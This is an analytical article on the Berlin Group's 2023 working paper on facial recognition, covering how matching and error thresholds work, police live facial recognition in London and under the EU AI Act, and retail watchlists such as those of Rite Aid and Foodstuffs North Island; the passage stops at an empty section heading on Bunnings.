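# The Berlin Group's working paper on facial recognition technology

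## The working paper, its authors and the technology it describes

Facial recognition technology is software that compares faces in images to verify or identify a person. Police forces, shops, banks and border agencies use it, and millions of people unlock their phones with it. A face is hard to change and easy to photograph from a distance, so the technology has become a continuing concern for data protection authorities, the independent public bodies that supervise data protection law. The Berlin Group's *Working Paper on Facial Recognition Technology* (2023) is one of their attempts to give common advice. In 36 pages, the group explains how the technology works, who uses it, what can go wrong, and what lawmakers and users should do about it.

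### The Berlin Group

The International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology is commonly known as the Berlin Group. Berlin's data protection commissioner initiated it in 1983 within the international conference of data protection commissioners. For decades the group dealt with telecommunications and had that word in its name. The old name still appears in the group's *Arbeitspapier zu Biometrie in der Online-Authentifizierung verabschiedet* (2017), a press release about an earlier paper on biometric logins. In March 2021 the chair passed from Berlin's commissioner to Ulrich Kelber, then Germany's Federal Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information. The federal commissioner's office (BfDI) also runs the secretariat.

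The BfDI's web page *Berlin Group* lists data protection authorities, government agencies, international organisations, non-governmental organisations and academics as members. Regulators seem to dominate in practice, at least at the June 2022 meeting in Tel Aviv, where members discussed a draft on facial recognition. In *69th meeting of Berlin Group held* (2022), Serbia's Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection named authorities from eleven countries, the European Data Protection Supervisor (which oversees the EU's own institutions) and one non-governmental organisation, EPIC from the United States.

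The group's papers are not legally binding. The BfDI calls them recommendations and guidelines, and a member authority that fines a company does so under its own country's law. A paper's influence therefore depends on who chooses to follow it. When Poland's authority, UODO, hosted the 77th meeting in June 2026, its president, Mirosław Wróblewski, called the group's documents a "valuable point of reference" for authorities, legislators and technology providers (UODO, 2026). This was a host's compliment and doesn't measure the documents' influence, but it does describe what the group aims for.

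### From draft to publication

The Tel Aviv meeting, on 1 and 2 June 2022, was the group's first in person in almost three years, according to *69th meeting of the International Working Group on Data Protection in Technology* (2022), a notice from the CNPD, Luxembourg's data protection authority. The agenda included facial recognition, smart cities and telemetry (the diagnostic data that devices send to their makers).

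It is not quite certain who wrote the facial recognition draft. Serbia's Commissioner for Information of Public Importance and Personal Data Protection said that the Israeli and German authorities wrote the drafts on telemetry and facial recognition, but did not specify who wrote which. A year later, in the BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* (2023), the German office and its Italian counterpart credited the telemetry paper to a German-led drafting team. If each authority wrote one draft, Israel's was the one on facial recognition. This inference fits the group's practice of having one authority lead the work on a paper, as the European Data Protection Supervisor did at the end of 2023 for a paper on central bank digital currencies. But the Commissioner's sentence could also mean that the two authorities shared both drafts.

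The date of adoption is also unclear. The group met in London on 29 and 30 November 2022, with more than 35 participants, and the BfDI (2022) and the UK Information Commissioner's Office announced afterwards that the discussions had led to the adoption of two papers, on smart cities and on facial recognition. Yet the Berlin Group also lists a June 2023 meeting in Rome on the title page, along with a "Written Procedure after this meeting". The joint statement from Rome covers the telemetry paper but not the facial recognition paper. Neither statement explains why a paper adopted in London needed a further procedure. A later case suggests a reason. In the BfDI's *Joint statement on Berlin Group* (2024), about a meeting in Ottawa, the hosts reported that members had supported a paper at the meeting and that a written procedure would follow "to formalize the adoption".

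Publication took another year. The BfDI released the text on 5 June 2024, eighteen months after the London meeting. In the accompanying press release, *Berlin Group adopts working paper on facial recognition technology* (2024), Kelber stressed the high risks of using facial recognition in public spaces.

Because of the delay, readers in the summer of 2024 got an account of the law and the technology as they stood in the autumn of 2022. The latest dated source in the footnotes is a news report of 30 August 2022 about a Chinese database of faces that was exposed on the internet for months. The European Union's AI Act appears only as a proposal.

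### What the group took from the Global Privacy Assembly

The Berlin Group began within a conference of commissioners now called the Global Privacy Assembly. In the *Adopted Resolution on Facial Recognition Technology* (2020), adopted that October, the Assembly's members told two of their working groups to develop common principles for the use of personal information in facial recognition in time for the 2021 session. The principles came a year late, in October 2022, at a session in Istanbul attended by more than 120 authorities, according to Biometric Update's *Global data privacy regulators set resolution on facial recognition at annual meeting*. The Berlin Group adopted its own paper in London a month later.

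There are six principles in the Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on Principles and Expectations for the Appropriate Use of Personal Information* (2022):

1. **Lawful basis.** An organisation should have a clear ground in law for collecting and using biometric data. It needs one for capturing a face and also for building the database with which it compares that face.
2. **Reasonableness, necessity and proportionality.** It should be able to show that the technology can achieve the purpose, that no less intrusive means reasonably would, and that the benefits clearly outweigh the risk of harm. Convenience is not necessity.
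3. **Protection of human rights.** It should assess and guard against unlawful or arbitrary interference with privacy and other rights, including the "chilling effect" on free expression and association.
4. **Transparency.** The people and groups affected should know about the use.
5. **Accountability.** Someone must answer for the system. In practice this means written policies, trained users, human review of important matches, regular audits and a way for people to challenge a decision.
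6. **Data protection principles.** All the general rules apply as well, among them limits on purpose and storage, security and data quality.

On the paper's first page, the Berlin Group declares its support for the Assembly's resolutions and says that it builds on them. The paper also borrows from their text. Its opening paragraph, which weighs public safety against surveillance, biased results and eroded privacy, closely follows the 2020 resolution, and a passage on warning signs repeats the 2022 resolution almost word for word. Under both, a sign should be visible before a person enters the area, point to any alternative way in, and make clear that the camera recognises faces and is not an ordinary security camera. Some of the similarity may be due to the same people being involved. The European Data Protection Supervisor and authorities from Canada, Switzerland and the United Kingdom sponsored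 the 2022 resolution, and all four had sent representatives to Tel Aviv.

The Berlin Group changed some of the text it copied from the Global Privacy Assembly. Where the Assembly wrote that signs "should" meet these conditions, the Berlin Group wrote "must". The Berlin Group was less strict on a related point. The Assembly states that a sign will generally not be enough by itself to inform people, whereas the Berlin Group only asks policy makers to consider whether a sign is appropriate notice. The largest difference is in scope. The Assembly addressed the users, developers and suppliers of facial recognition and expressly left aside what governments and regulators should do. The Berlin Group addresses that question and includes legal bans among the possible answers.

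### How a computer matches faces

The group's account of the technology relies on a July 2020 report by the US Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency. Matching faces takes several steps.

First the system captures a digital image, called the probe image, which may be a photo or a frame of video. The software then checks whether the image contains a face. If it does, the software corrects the image for lighting, colour, size and angle, and extracts the distinctive features of the face to create a template, a mathematical representation of the face. An algorithm then compares this template with one or more stored templates and calculates a similarity score, which estimates how likely it is that two images show the same person. If the score is above a threshold chosen in advance, the system reports a match.

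Developers generally train the feature extraction algorithm on large collections of face images, rather than writing its rules by hand, until it has learned which parts of a face help to tell people apart. Personal data therefore enter the process at least three times: when a developer trains the algorithm, when someone builds the database and when a camera captures the probe image. The Berlin Group concludes that each of these steps needs its own legal basis (a ground in law that permits that use of the data).

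The group distinguishes four functions of such software, and much of its later argument turns on which one is in play.

*Detection* establishes only that an image contains a face. *Verification* is a one-to-one comparison that checks whether a person is who they claim to be. The usual example is a passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photo. *Identification* is a one-to-many comparison that searches a set of known faces for an unknown one. Police may run such a search on old footage, or they may use live facial recognition, which compares passers-by with a watchlist (the set of faces being sought) in real time.

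*Facial analysis* means inferring traits such as age, gender or emotion from a face, with or without identifying the person. The group treats it as a separate technology with separate dangers. It writes that systems claiming to read emotions or sort people by character "do not and cannot work". The footnote to that sentence cites three press articles, which is thin support for such a flat claim. The next paragraphs give better support, noting that people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and citing research by Lauren Rhue, who found that emotion-reading software assigned more aggressive emotions to Black faces than to White ones, whatever their expression. Kelber said in the press release that the members had agreed to reject such systems. The group is more reserved in its recommendations, where it writes that "many have proposed" a ban.

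### Two kinds of error and the threshold between them

A match is a statement of probability. The Berlin Group explains this by quoting at length from guidance that Canada's privacy commissioner issued for police agencies in 2022. The guidance defines two errors. In a false positive, the system reports a match for the wrong person. In a false negative, it misses a match for someone whose face is in the database.

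The threshold affects both kinds of error. Two photos of the same person never give identical templates, because light, angle, age and expression differ, and two strangers may look alike. The scores of true pairs and false pairs therefore overlap, and no threshold separates them cleanly. Raising the threshold rejects more of the lookalikes but also more of the true pairs whose photos were poor, while lowering it accepts more of both.

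Suppose a camera at a railway station compares 50,000 passers-by a day with a watchlist of 1,000 faces, making 50 million comparisons. If one in 100,000 comparisons between different people scores above the threshold, the system raises about 500 false alerts a day. If the operator raises the threshold so that only one in a million produces a false match, the false alerts fall to about 50. But the system may then miss a wanted man who walks by in bad light and whose score would have cleared the old threshold. Even if ten people on the watchlist pass through that day and the system catches them all, five in six alerts at the higher threshold are false. A passport gate has a much easier task because it makes only one comparison per traveller. At the first error rate, even if all 50,000 travellers carried a stranger's passport, the gate would wrongly accept about one every two days.

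This arithmetic underlies the Berlin Group's warning that even a small error rate can affect many innocent people in busy places. It also shows why a single accuracy figure means little unless the reader knows the function, the threshold and the size of the database.

The trade-off holds for a given algorithm and set of images. A better algorithm or better images can reduce both errors, and worse ones can increase both. The Canadian guidance notes that low-quality images make matching less accurate and that false negatives rise with the years between two photos of the same person. It adds that error rates can differ considerably by race and gender, particularly where the training images left some groups out, so a single threshold may work less well for some groups than for others.

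The group leaves the choice of threshold to the controller, the organisation that decides why and how personal data are processed. The controller should base it on which error does more harm in its own setting. This is fairly simple for a phone lock, where a false positive lets a stranger in and a false negative makes the owner spend a few seconds typing a code. With a police camera, a false positive may lead officers to stop an innocent person, and a false negative may mean they miss a dangerous one. The group gives no maximum error rate for either case, but it asks controllers to define their own performance requirements, record errors, and stop using a system that falls short until they have upgraded it. A well-trained person should make any decision about someone that results from a match, such as refusing entry or detaining them.

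### How the paper is built, and for whom

After the technical opening, the group surveys the uses of facial recognition, from door locks and shop security to schools, borders and policing. It then describes the risks: the loss of anonymity in public places, error and bias, the theft of data that people cannot replace as they would a password, and the added dangers of live use. The last twelve pages contain the recommendations.

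The paper's recommendations begin with a risk assessment, which the controller should carry out before installing anything. The group lists features that raise the risk, including a large number of people in view, a central database, a search function, collection without consent and a location open to anyone. The next sections cover bans, legal basis, transparency, accuracy and security.

The group addresses policy makers, controllers and the firms that process data for controllers, and lists its recommendations to them together. It asks policy makers to set clear rules, which "may include a legal ban on certain or all usages", but does not say which option they should choose. It makes more definite demands of controllers. An organisation that wants to use facial recognition in a place open to the public should first consult the data protection authority, and should not install the system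 until there has been a public debate and a law explicitly regulates such use.

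## Police cameras in public places

The Berlin Group demands a public debate and an explicit law because nearly everyone who walks past a camera in a public place is of no interest to the police.

### The objection to scanning crowds

To find a wanted person, a live facial recognition system must measure the faces of everyone else in the street. The Berlin Group considers this a breach of privacy because no public interest justifies capturing innocent passers-by. It adds that being seen at a demonstration can suggest a person's political opinions, at a clinic an illness, and at a church, mosque or LGBT venue their religion or sexual orientation. People who know this may avoid such places, and even railway stations. The group calls this a chilling effect on free movement, speech and religion, and on the right to health services.

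To learn that a woman visited a clinic, the operator must identify her, or keep her image or template until someone can. A system that compares each face with a watchlist and immediately deletes those that do not match leaves no record of their visits. The Berlin Group partly concedes this when it writes that live systems that store nothing may carry a smaller risk of a data breach. The clinic example is therefore mainly an argument against long retention, large watchlists and later searches of stored footage. Still, a passer-by cannot see which kind of system she is walking past, and the operator can change the watchlist or the retention period without touching the camera, so her caution may be reasonable even where no record exists. The group cites no study of whether people actually stay away because of the cameras.

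### What police would have to show

Besides the debate, the law and prior consultation of the data protection authority, the group sets a necessity test, under which the system must protect an important public interest that less invasive means cannot protect. The only example is "preventing serious harm in case of a circumstantiated threat to national security", meaning a threat supported by specific facts. A search for shoplifters would fall far short of that standard, although the words "such as" before the example leave room for other purposes. There must also be reasonable limits on where the cameras stand, what they film, how long they run and how long the operator keeps the footage.

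A recent trial in London shows how hard it is to apply the necessity test. From October 2025 to March 2026, the city's main police force, the Metropolitan Police Service (the Met), ran live facial recognition from fixed cameras in the borough of Croydon. More than 470,000 people passed the cameras and the Met made 173 arrests, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). That is about one arrest for every 2,700 people scanned. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) that those arrested included suspects in rape, kidnap and sexual assault cases. It also reports that crime in the area fell by 10.5% from the previous year, and offences linked to violence against women and girls by 21%.

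These figures show that the cameras find people, but not that they are necessary, since the Home Office does not estimate how many of the 173 the police would have caught by ordinary means, such as going to a known address. It also does not compare Croydon with a similar area without cameras, so the fall in crime may have had other causes. Whether one arrest justifies 2,700 scans depends on the offence and on what happens to the other 2,699 scans, and the group does not say how to weigh these two factors.

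### When the public need not know

The group says the public should generally know about facial recognition in public spaces, as long as telling them does not interfere with the purpose of the system. It would allow some cameras to operate without notice, but only with adequate safeguards and a legal basis in the public interest that makes the secrecy "necessary and proportionate in a democratic society".

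Without those further requirements, the police could almost always rely on the exception, because a sign always interferes a little with a search for fugitives, who can read it and avoid the camera. How much the rule limits the police therefore depends almost entirely on the safeguards, which the group does not specify.

London's experience supports a narrow reading of the exception. The Met runs its live system under a policy for overt use, and the Croydon cameras still led to 173 arrests. Openness did not defeat the purpose, though nobody knows how many wanted people turned back. Secrecy also prevents people from asking to see or delete their data, as the group says elsewhere in the paper, because they don't know that a system has captured their face. The paper doesn't limit the exception to a single operation, such as the search for a kidnapper, or require the police to inform an independent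 body at the time and the public afterwards. These conditions would make the exception more defensible.

### A ban or regulated use

On the main political question, the Berlin Group reports what others have proposed and leaves the choice to lawmakers.

In a joint opinion on the draft AI Act in June 2021, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor called for a general ban on using AI to recognise human features automatically in publicly accessible spaces. The ban would cover a person's walk and voice as well as the face. They objected partly because such systems process the data of a great many people to identify a few. They also held that live facial recognition may call into question the very essence of rights such as privacy. On this view, better software would not solve the problem,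 because the scanning itself is harmful.

The European Parliament followed in October 2021 with a non-binding resolution calling for a permanent ban on the automated recognition of individuals in public spaces, on the principle that the authorities should monitor only people suspected of a crime. The group also lists bans in several American states, but some cover only certain uses. California's applied to police body cameras and lapsed at the start of 2023.

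The police begin their case with the people the cameras have caught. In *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026), an AFP report published by Digital Journal, Mark Rowley, the head of the Met, argues that policing "will fail" unless it uses technology to keep pace with criminals. The Home Office quotes Shabana Mahmood, the home secretary, calling facial recognition the biggest breakthrough for catching criminals since DNA matching. It also quotes Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, who stresses that a police officer makes the final decision. Supporters of regulated use accept that the technology needs limits but deny that it is illegitimate in itself.

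The two sides disagree about how serious an intrusion it is to measure a person's face and then delete the data. Accuracy, deletion and oversight are the safeguards that matter if the intrusion is slight, but they cannot justify scanning a whole crowd if it is serious. The group's argument about innocent passers-by points towards a ban, while its conditions for public use assume that some scanning is acceptable. The group may have included both positions in order to reach agreement. Its meeting in Tel Aviv included the European Data Protection Supervisor, a co-author of the joint opinion, as well as authorities from countries outside the EU.

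In practice the group's position resembles a moratorium, because a country that followed it would keep the cameras off until it had a law. In 2019 more than 100 organisations made a similar request, asking countries to suspend facial recognition for mass surveillance until they had set legal rules and technical standards.

### How often the police stop the wrong person

A false match can lead to something much more intrusive than a brief scan. The Berlin Group describes how the Metropolitan Police, while testing its facial recognition system, wrongly matched a fourteen-year-old London boy in school uniform. Plainclothes officers surrounded him, took him into a side street and questioned him. Later analysis found that the match had not been credible.

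The story comes from the *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, which Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex published in 2019. They observed six of the Met's ten trials between June 2018 and February 2019, following officers in the control room and on the street. The system produced 42 matches that they could assess. Officers in the control room rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd, and officers stopped the other 22. Identity checks showed that the system was right about eight and wrong about 14.

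The researchers could confirm only eight of 42 matches, or 19%. The figures also raise doubts about the group's advice that a trained person should make the final decision. Officers filtered out many bad matches, but nearly two thirds of those they then stopped were the wrong people. Fussey and Murray described a presumption in favour of intervening once the computer had raised an alert.

The Met replied that its system made an error in only about one case in 1,000. The two figures are compatible because Fussey and Murray divided by the number of matches, while the Met divided by the number of faces scanned.

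Suppose, as an invented example, that 100,000 people pass a camera and five of them are on the watchlist. If the system raises one false alert per 10,000 people and finds 80% of its targets, it produces ten false alerts and four true ones. The police can report the error rate as 0.01% of people scanned, while a critic can report it as 71% of alerts. With a stricter threshold, the system raises one false alert per 50,000 people and finds 60% of its targets, producing two false alerts and three true ones. The share of alerts that are wrong falls to 40%, but the system now misses two people on the watchlist instead of one.

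The Met's recent results are far better than those of the trials. Its annual report on live facial recognition, published in 2025, counts ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned in a year. There were about 2,000 alerts in all, so roughly one in 200 was wrong. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned Black people. The count does not include false negatives, since the police do not know which wanted people passed unrecognised.

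#### Error rates by race and sex

Ten cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but they fit a pattern the Berlin Group warned of. The group's own evidence is weaker than it looks, because its description of a US federal study comes from a *Washington Post* article. The group writes that the study found Asian and African American people "up to 100 times more likely to be misidentified than white men", which is the newspaper's wording. The study is *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (2019), by Patrick Grother, Mei Ngan and Kayee Hanaoka of NIST, the US government's standards institute.

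The NIST researchers tested 189 algorithms on about 18 million photographs. Many of the algorithms produced false positives 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. This range applies to one-to-one comparisons (verification), so it describes the risk that a passport gate or a phone accepts a stranger, not the risk that a police search picks out an innocent person. In one-to-many searches, the researchers also found more false positives for Black women, though not with every algorithm, and the algorithms with the smallest differences between groups were also among the most accurate. Differences in false negatives were much smaller.

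The group makes a second mistake when it writes that false identifications and failures to identify are much more frequent for darker-skinned, non-binary and transgender people. It cites a press report on an MIT study of Amazon's software, which mistook women for men in 19% of cases and had an error rate of 31% for Black women. The software made these errors in guessing a person's gender, which is a form of facial analysis. The group elsewhere distinguishes facial analysis from facial recognition. Software may be bad at one and good at the other, so the MIT figures do not measure how often facial recognition would lead police to stop the wrong woman.

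British tests have since provided more relevant evidence. In December 2025, the National Physical Laboratory published results for the algorithm police use to search the national database of custody photographs. At a low threshold, the search returned a false positive for 0.04% of white subjects, 4% of Asian subjects and 5.5% of Black subjects. At least one police identification system therefore has a gap of more than a hundredfold, although the group had no evidence of this in 2022. The test covered searches of stored images, not live cameras. The Home Office says that a new algorithm for such searches has proved "highly accurate and without bias" and that forces can adopt it from 2027. It says the algorithm in the live facial recognition vans it has funded has also been independently tested, but its announcement gives no error rates for either algorithm.

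Even an unbiased algorithm may produce more false alerts about some groups than others. A false alert requires a passer-by who resembles someone on the watchlist, so a list with many young Black men will tend to produce false alerts about young Black men. The Canadian guidance that the Berlin Group quotes describes a "feedback loop" of this kind, in which a lopsided database leads police to suspect the same communities repeatedly, which makes the database more lopsided. Testing the software for bias does not address this problem, so someone has to examine the list.

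### The European Union's rule and its exceptions

The EU rejected the general ban that its data protection bodies had wanted and adopted a narrower one. Article 5 of the AI Act prohibits police from using real-time remote biometric identification in publicly accessible spaces, except for three purposes. Police may use it to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific, substantial and imminent threat to life or safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to find people suspected of certain listed offences, such as murder and rape, that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

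Even for these purposes, the use must be strictly necessary, aimed at particular individuals, and limited in time and place. A judge or an independent authority must approve it in advance, except in urgent cases, when the police must apply for approval within 24 hours. The police must also assess the effect on fundamental rights and notify the data protection authority of each use. These exceptions apply only in countries that have passed their own law permitting them, and a country may keep the full ban.

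The prohibition took effect on 2 February 2025, according to AI Law Wiki's *EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026* (2026). Amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026 did not roll back this prohibition or anything else already in force, and they added two new prohibitions, according to the online guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The recitals published by the Council of the EU (2026) show that the new prohibitions concern sexual images made without consent and child abuse material. However, the amendments postponed by 16 months the Act's obligations for listed high-risk uses, which include police searches of recorded footage.

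The Act's rules on live cameras meet most of the group's conditions and go further in one respect, by requiring police to obtain permission rather than only consult an authority. Its definitions are also broad. In the amended text that the law firm Osborne Clarke published as *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a publicly accessible space may be privately owned, and "real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the rule by waiting a few minutes. But the Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for national security, so it may not cover the only purpose the Berlin Group names as important enough to justify public cameras.

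### Britain, where the cameras came before the law

British police are not subject to the AI Act, and Britain has no statute specifically on facial recognition. The legal requirements are spread across what the Home Office calls a "vast patchwork system". In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over where to place the cameras and whom to put on the watchlist. The Met's policy of September 2024 has now passed a similar test.

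Shaun Thompson, a community worker, brought that case with Silkie Carlo, the director of the civil liberties organisation Big Brother Watch. The Met's system had mistaken Thompson for his brother, who was on a watchlist. Officers stopped him and threatened to arrest him when he refused to give fingerprints, according to a law firm's note, CMS's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police's live facial recognition policy* (2026). The High Court dismissed the challenge on 21 April 2026, according to its summary, *The King (Shaun Thompson and Silkie Carlo) v The Commissioner of Police* (2026). Local Government Lawyer's *High Court upholds Metropolitan Police live facial recognition policy* reports that the judges found the policy compatible with the rights to private life, expression and assembly, and rejected the argument that it gave officers too much discretion.

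The ruling in the Met's favour was narrow. The claimants challenged the wording of one policy. As CMS points out, they did not argue that live facial recognition is unlawful in itself or that the police lack the power to use it. Page (2026), in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy*, argues that this narrow framing left significant questions unanswered. The court also remarked that the risk of racial discrimination was "no more than faintly asserted", as quoted in Biometric Update's *London police win legal challenge against live facial recognition deployment*. This was a comment on the argument put to the judges, not a finding that the software treats everyone alike. The claimants were expected to appeal, according to Starkey (2026), in *High Court challenge to Met Police's controversial use of facial recognition*.

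The government has accepted that a specific law is needed. According to the Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), it held a public consultation from December 2025 to February 2026 and also drew on a survey of 3,920 adults. Under the plans of 4 November 2026, police use must be proportionate and led by intelligence, which means officers must believe that wanted people could be in the area. A new watchdog will oversee the police and could, in extreme cases, ask a court to stop a force from using the technology. Independent tests for bias will become compulsory.

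With these plans, Britain would meet the group's demands for a public debate and an explicit law, though years after the first cameras. It would still fall well short on the purposes for which the cameras are used. Police use them to look for wanted people, who in a city the size of London could be in almost any busy street, and also to check people who are not wanted. At the 2026 Notting Hill Carnival they stopped 86 registered sex offenders and arrested seven of them for breaching orders or notification requirements. Such checks would be hard to fit into the exceptions of the AI Act, and harder still to justify under the group's standard, which requires a threat that nothing less invasive can avert.

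William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises the government on police biometrics, welcomed the plans but noticed the same gap. In *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), published on 17 November, he asks how necessity and proportionality will be measured and whether the watchdog will have enough money. The government had not yet introduced its Police Reform Bill in Parliament when he wrote. On 25 November, Parliament's Home Affairs Committee announced an inquiry into police technology and noted concerns about bias in facial recognition (*New inquiry*, 2026). The Met had announced in June that it would put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of the year.

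## Shops, malls and other private firms

A shop can refuse people entry, though it cannot arrest them, and someone turned away by the local supermarket loses a place to buy food. The Berlin Group counts malls as public places, like streets, so its strict conditions for public cameras also cover private firms. The AI Act's ban on live identification applies only to law enforcement. A European shop that wants to scan its customers is therefore governed mainly by general data protection law, as it was when the group wrote.

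### Three early rulings against retailers

Cameras at the entrance of a Dutch supermarket scanned every visitor's face and compared it with photos of people banned from shops. The software deleted faces that did not match within seconds. The supermarket switched the system off in December 2019 but wanted to use it again, and the Dutch data protection authority sent it a formal warning.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), nobody may use biometric data to identify people unless an exception applies. The supermarket argued that customers had consented by walking in past a warning, but the authority held that consent must be explicit. It also rejected the argument that security made the system necessary. Dutch law allows an exception for security only when there is a substantial public interest, and the authority gave the example of protecting a nuclear power plant. The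 Berlin Group summarises the ruling as barring shops from using live facial recognition for security "apart from exceptional and rare cases".

Four Canadian Tire shops in British Columbia ran similar watchlists between 2018 and 2021. The province's privacy commissioner found that they had neither properly notified customers nor obtained their consent, as its Personal Information Protection Act requires. Consent would not have been enough, because the shops had also failed to show that their purpose was reasonable. The commissioner published these findings in April 2023, five months after the London meeting, so the Berlin Group must have added the case after it first adopted its paper.

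The mall owner Cadillac Fairview built cameras into the information screens of 12 Canadian malls to study foot traffic and estimate visitors' age and gender. Three Canadian privacy commissioners reported in October 2020 that the software had converted faces into numerical representations and that a contractor had stored about five million of them. The company said it had not known about the database. It pointed to stickers on the mall doors that referred visitors to its privacy policy, but the commissioners found that the stickers did not secure the meaningful consent required by federal and provincial law.

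### Why consent rarely works at a shop door

The Berlin Group questions whether people can freely consent to a face scan when a firm offers no simple alternative, such as a code or password, because refusing may be too hard. It has the same doubt where one side holds power over the other, as an employer does over staff. It mentions a Swedish school that the data protection authority fined because pupils could not validly consent. The group describes this as a case about software that monitors pupils' attention, but the school had used facial recognition to take attendance. The reasoning about consent applies to both uses.

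Even a sign that meets the group's conditions may leave people without a choice. It must list any alternative way in, but if a shop scans faces at its only entrance, customers can avoid the scan only by shopping elsewhere. By the group's reasoning, the consent of those who enter would be doubtful.

A shop cannot rely on consent to run a watchlist, because banned shoplifters would decline the scan. It must scan people who have not agreed, so it needs another legal basis, and countries differ in which ones they accept.

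### Rite Aid and the harm of a careless watchlist

The Berlin Group mentions briefly that the American pharmacy chain Rite Aid installed facial recognition in high-theft shops to deter thieves and protect staff and customers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, gave a much worse account in a December 2023 complaint. It alleged that Rite Aid used the technology from 2012 to 2020 with a watchlist of tens of thousands of people, many with poor-quality photos. According to the FTC, the system produced thousands of false positives, and one watchlist entry set off more than 900 alerts at over 130 shops in five days. Staff followed customers, searched them, accused them in front of their families or called the police. One of the people they searched was an eleven-year-old girl.

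The FTC treated this as an unfair business practice because Rite Aid had not taken reasonable steps to prevent foreseeable harm. It did not hold that scanning shoppers is illegal in itself. Its order banned the company from using facial recognition for surveillance for five years and required it to delete the images and any algorithms developed from them. Rite Aid disputed the allegations but settled, so no court ruled on them. The Berlin Group last discussed its paper in June 2023, six months before the order, which the published text does not mention.

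### The New Zealand supermarket trial

The Berlin Group also mentions a New Zealand supermarket chain that compared shoppers with a database of suspected thieves. A later trial there gives much better evidence of what such a system does. On the Privacy Commissioner's recommendation, Foodstuffs North Island, which franchises more than 300 shops, tested live facial recognition in 25 supermarkets from February to September 2024.

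The cameras scanned faces 225,972,004 times, including repeat scans of the same person, according to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *FRT Inquiry* (2025). The system deleted 99.999% of the scans within a minute. It raised 1,742 alerts, of which staff confirmed 1,208, or 69%. Some of the other 534 may have been correct, but staff evidently caught many mistakes before acting on them.

The commissioner, Michael Webster, found that the trial complied with the Privacy Act. He considered the intrusion high because the cameras captured every visitor, but found that the safeguards had reduced it to an acceptable level. An independent evaluator estimated that serious harm fell by 16% and that the system prevented about 115 serious incidents. That is one prevented incident for every two million scans, though a shopper who passes several cameras is scanned several times.

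In the Office of the Privacy Commissioner's *Supermarket trial of FRT inquiry results announced*, Webster also noted that the software had not been trained on New Zealand's population, so he could not be confident about its effect on Māori and Pacific people. While he was still evaluating the trial, Consumer NZ's *Foodstuffs North Island's facial recognition trial* reported that the company had gathered no evidence on whether its use of the technology was racially discriminatory.

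### One watchlist, factor by factor

Foodstuffs North Island has kept the system. Its *Facial Recognition Technology Privacy Impact Assessment Report* (2026) describes the current version in enough detail to assess it against the Berlin Group's risk checklist.

| Factor | What would lower the risk | The supermarkets' system in August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| People affected | Scanning few people | Scans everyone who enters, including children |
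| Storage | Templates on a person's own card or device | A separate watchlist for each shop, on servers in New Zealand |
| Search function | None | Searches the watchlist for every face |
| Live matching or retention | Live matching without storage | Deletes faces without a match within 60 seconds and matched ones at midnight; keeps accomplices on the watchlist for three months and offenders for up to two years |
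| Form of template | An encoded template without the photo | An encrypted template, with the photo kept as well |
| Enrolment | Manual | Manual, with checks by two trained staff; no under-18s |
| Consent and transparency | Informed consent in advance | No consent; large signs at every entrance, in English and Māori |
| Access permissions | Very few | Trained shop staff, with limited access for head office and suppliers |
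| Type of space | Private, with controlled access | A supermarket open to anyone |

Some of these design choices reduce the risk. Quick deletion leaves no record of most shoppers. Separate watchlists limit the damage from a bad entry to one shop, whereas at Rite Aid one entry caused false alerts across the country. Manual enrolment prevents the software from adding people to a watchlist by itself.

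Foodstuffs has also raised the threshold to 93%, from 90% at the start of the trial and 92.5% later. It calls this an "accuracy level", which is misleading because the figure is a similarity score, and a score of 93% does not mean the match has a 93% chance of being right. During the trial, staff could confirm only 69% of the alerts, although all of them had scored at least 90%.

Other risks come with any watchlist. The shop has to scan everyone without their consent and check each face against the list, and it cannot ask banned customers to carry their own templates on a card. Verification, such as unlocking a phone by face, does better on the checklist. A shop can use the checklist to make a watchlist safer, but no watchlist can qualify as low-risk under it.

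The list itself may also be unfair. Staff, rather than a court, decide who has offended, and the grounds include verbal assault, damage to property and theft of high-value goods. A person on the list can ask by email to be removed, but the shop makes the decision and removes people only "in limited circumstances". Better matching would not help someone the staff had wrongly accused.

### When a watchlist leaks

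The Berlin Group warns that criminals could use stolen facial data to impersonate people, enter their accounts or blackmail them. Victims can't change their faces the way they would change a leaked password. The paper also describes two attacks on facial recognition. In a morphing attack, someone blends photos of two people into one image so that both can pass with the same document. In a presentation attack, someone holds up a photo or wears a mask to pass as another person or avoid recognition.

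The face may be the least secret part of a shop's watchlist, since anyone can photograph a face in the street. A Foodstuffs entry also links the face to a description of an alleged offence and, if the shop has it, a name, so a leak would make the accusation public. The group's advice to store templates separately from identifying information therefore matters as much here as encryption.

The group also recommends renewable templates, which the software transforms with a secret key before storing them. If a thief copies a template, the operator cancels the key and uses another to create a new template from the same face, so the stolen copy no longer matches. This does not help if a photo leaks. The group advises deleting photos once the software has made a template and no longer needs them. But shops need to keep the photos, the data that would do the most harm in a leak, because staff cannot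 check an alert for a false match by comparing two strings of numbers.

### Australia's disagreement over Bunnings

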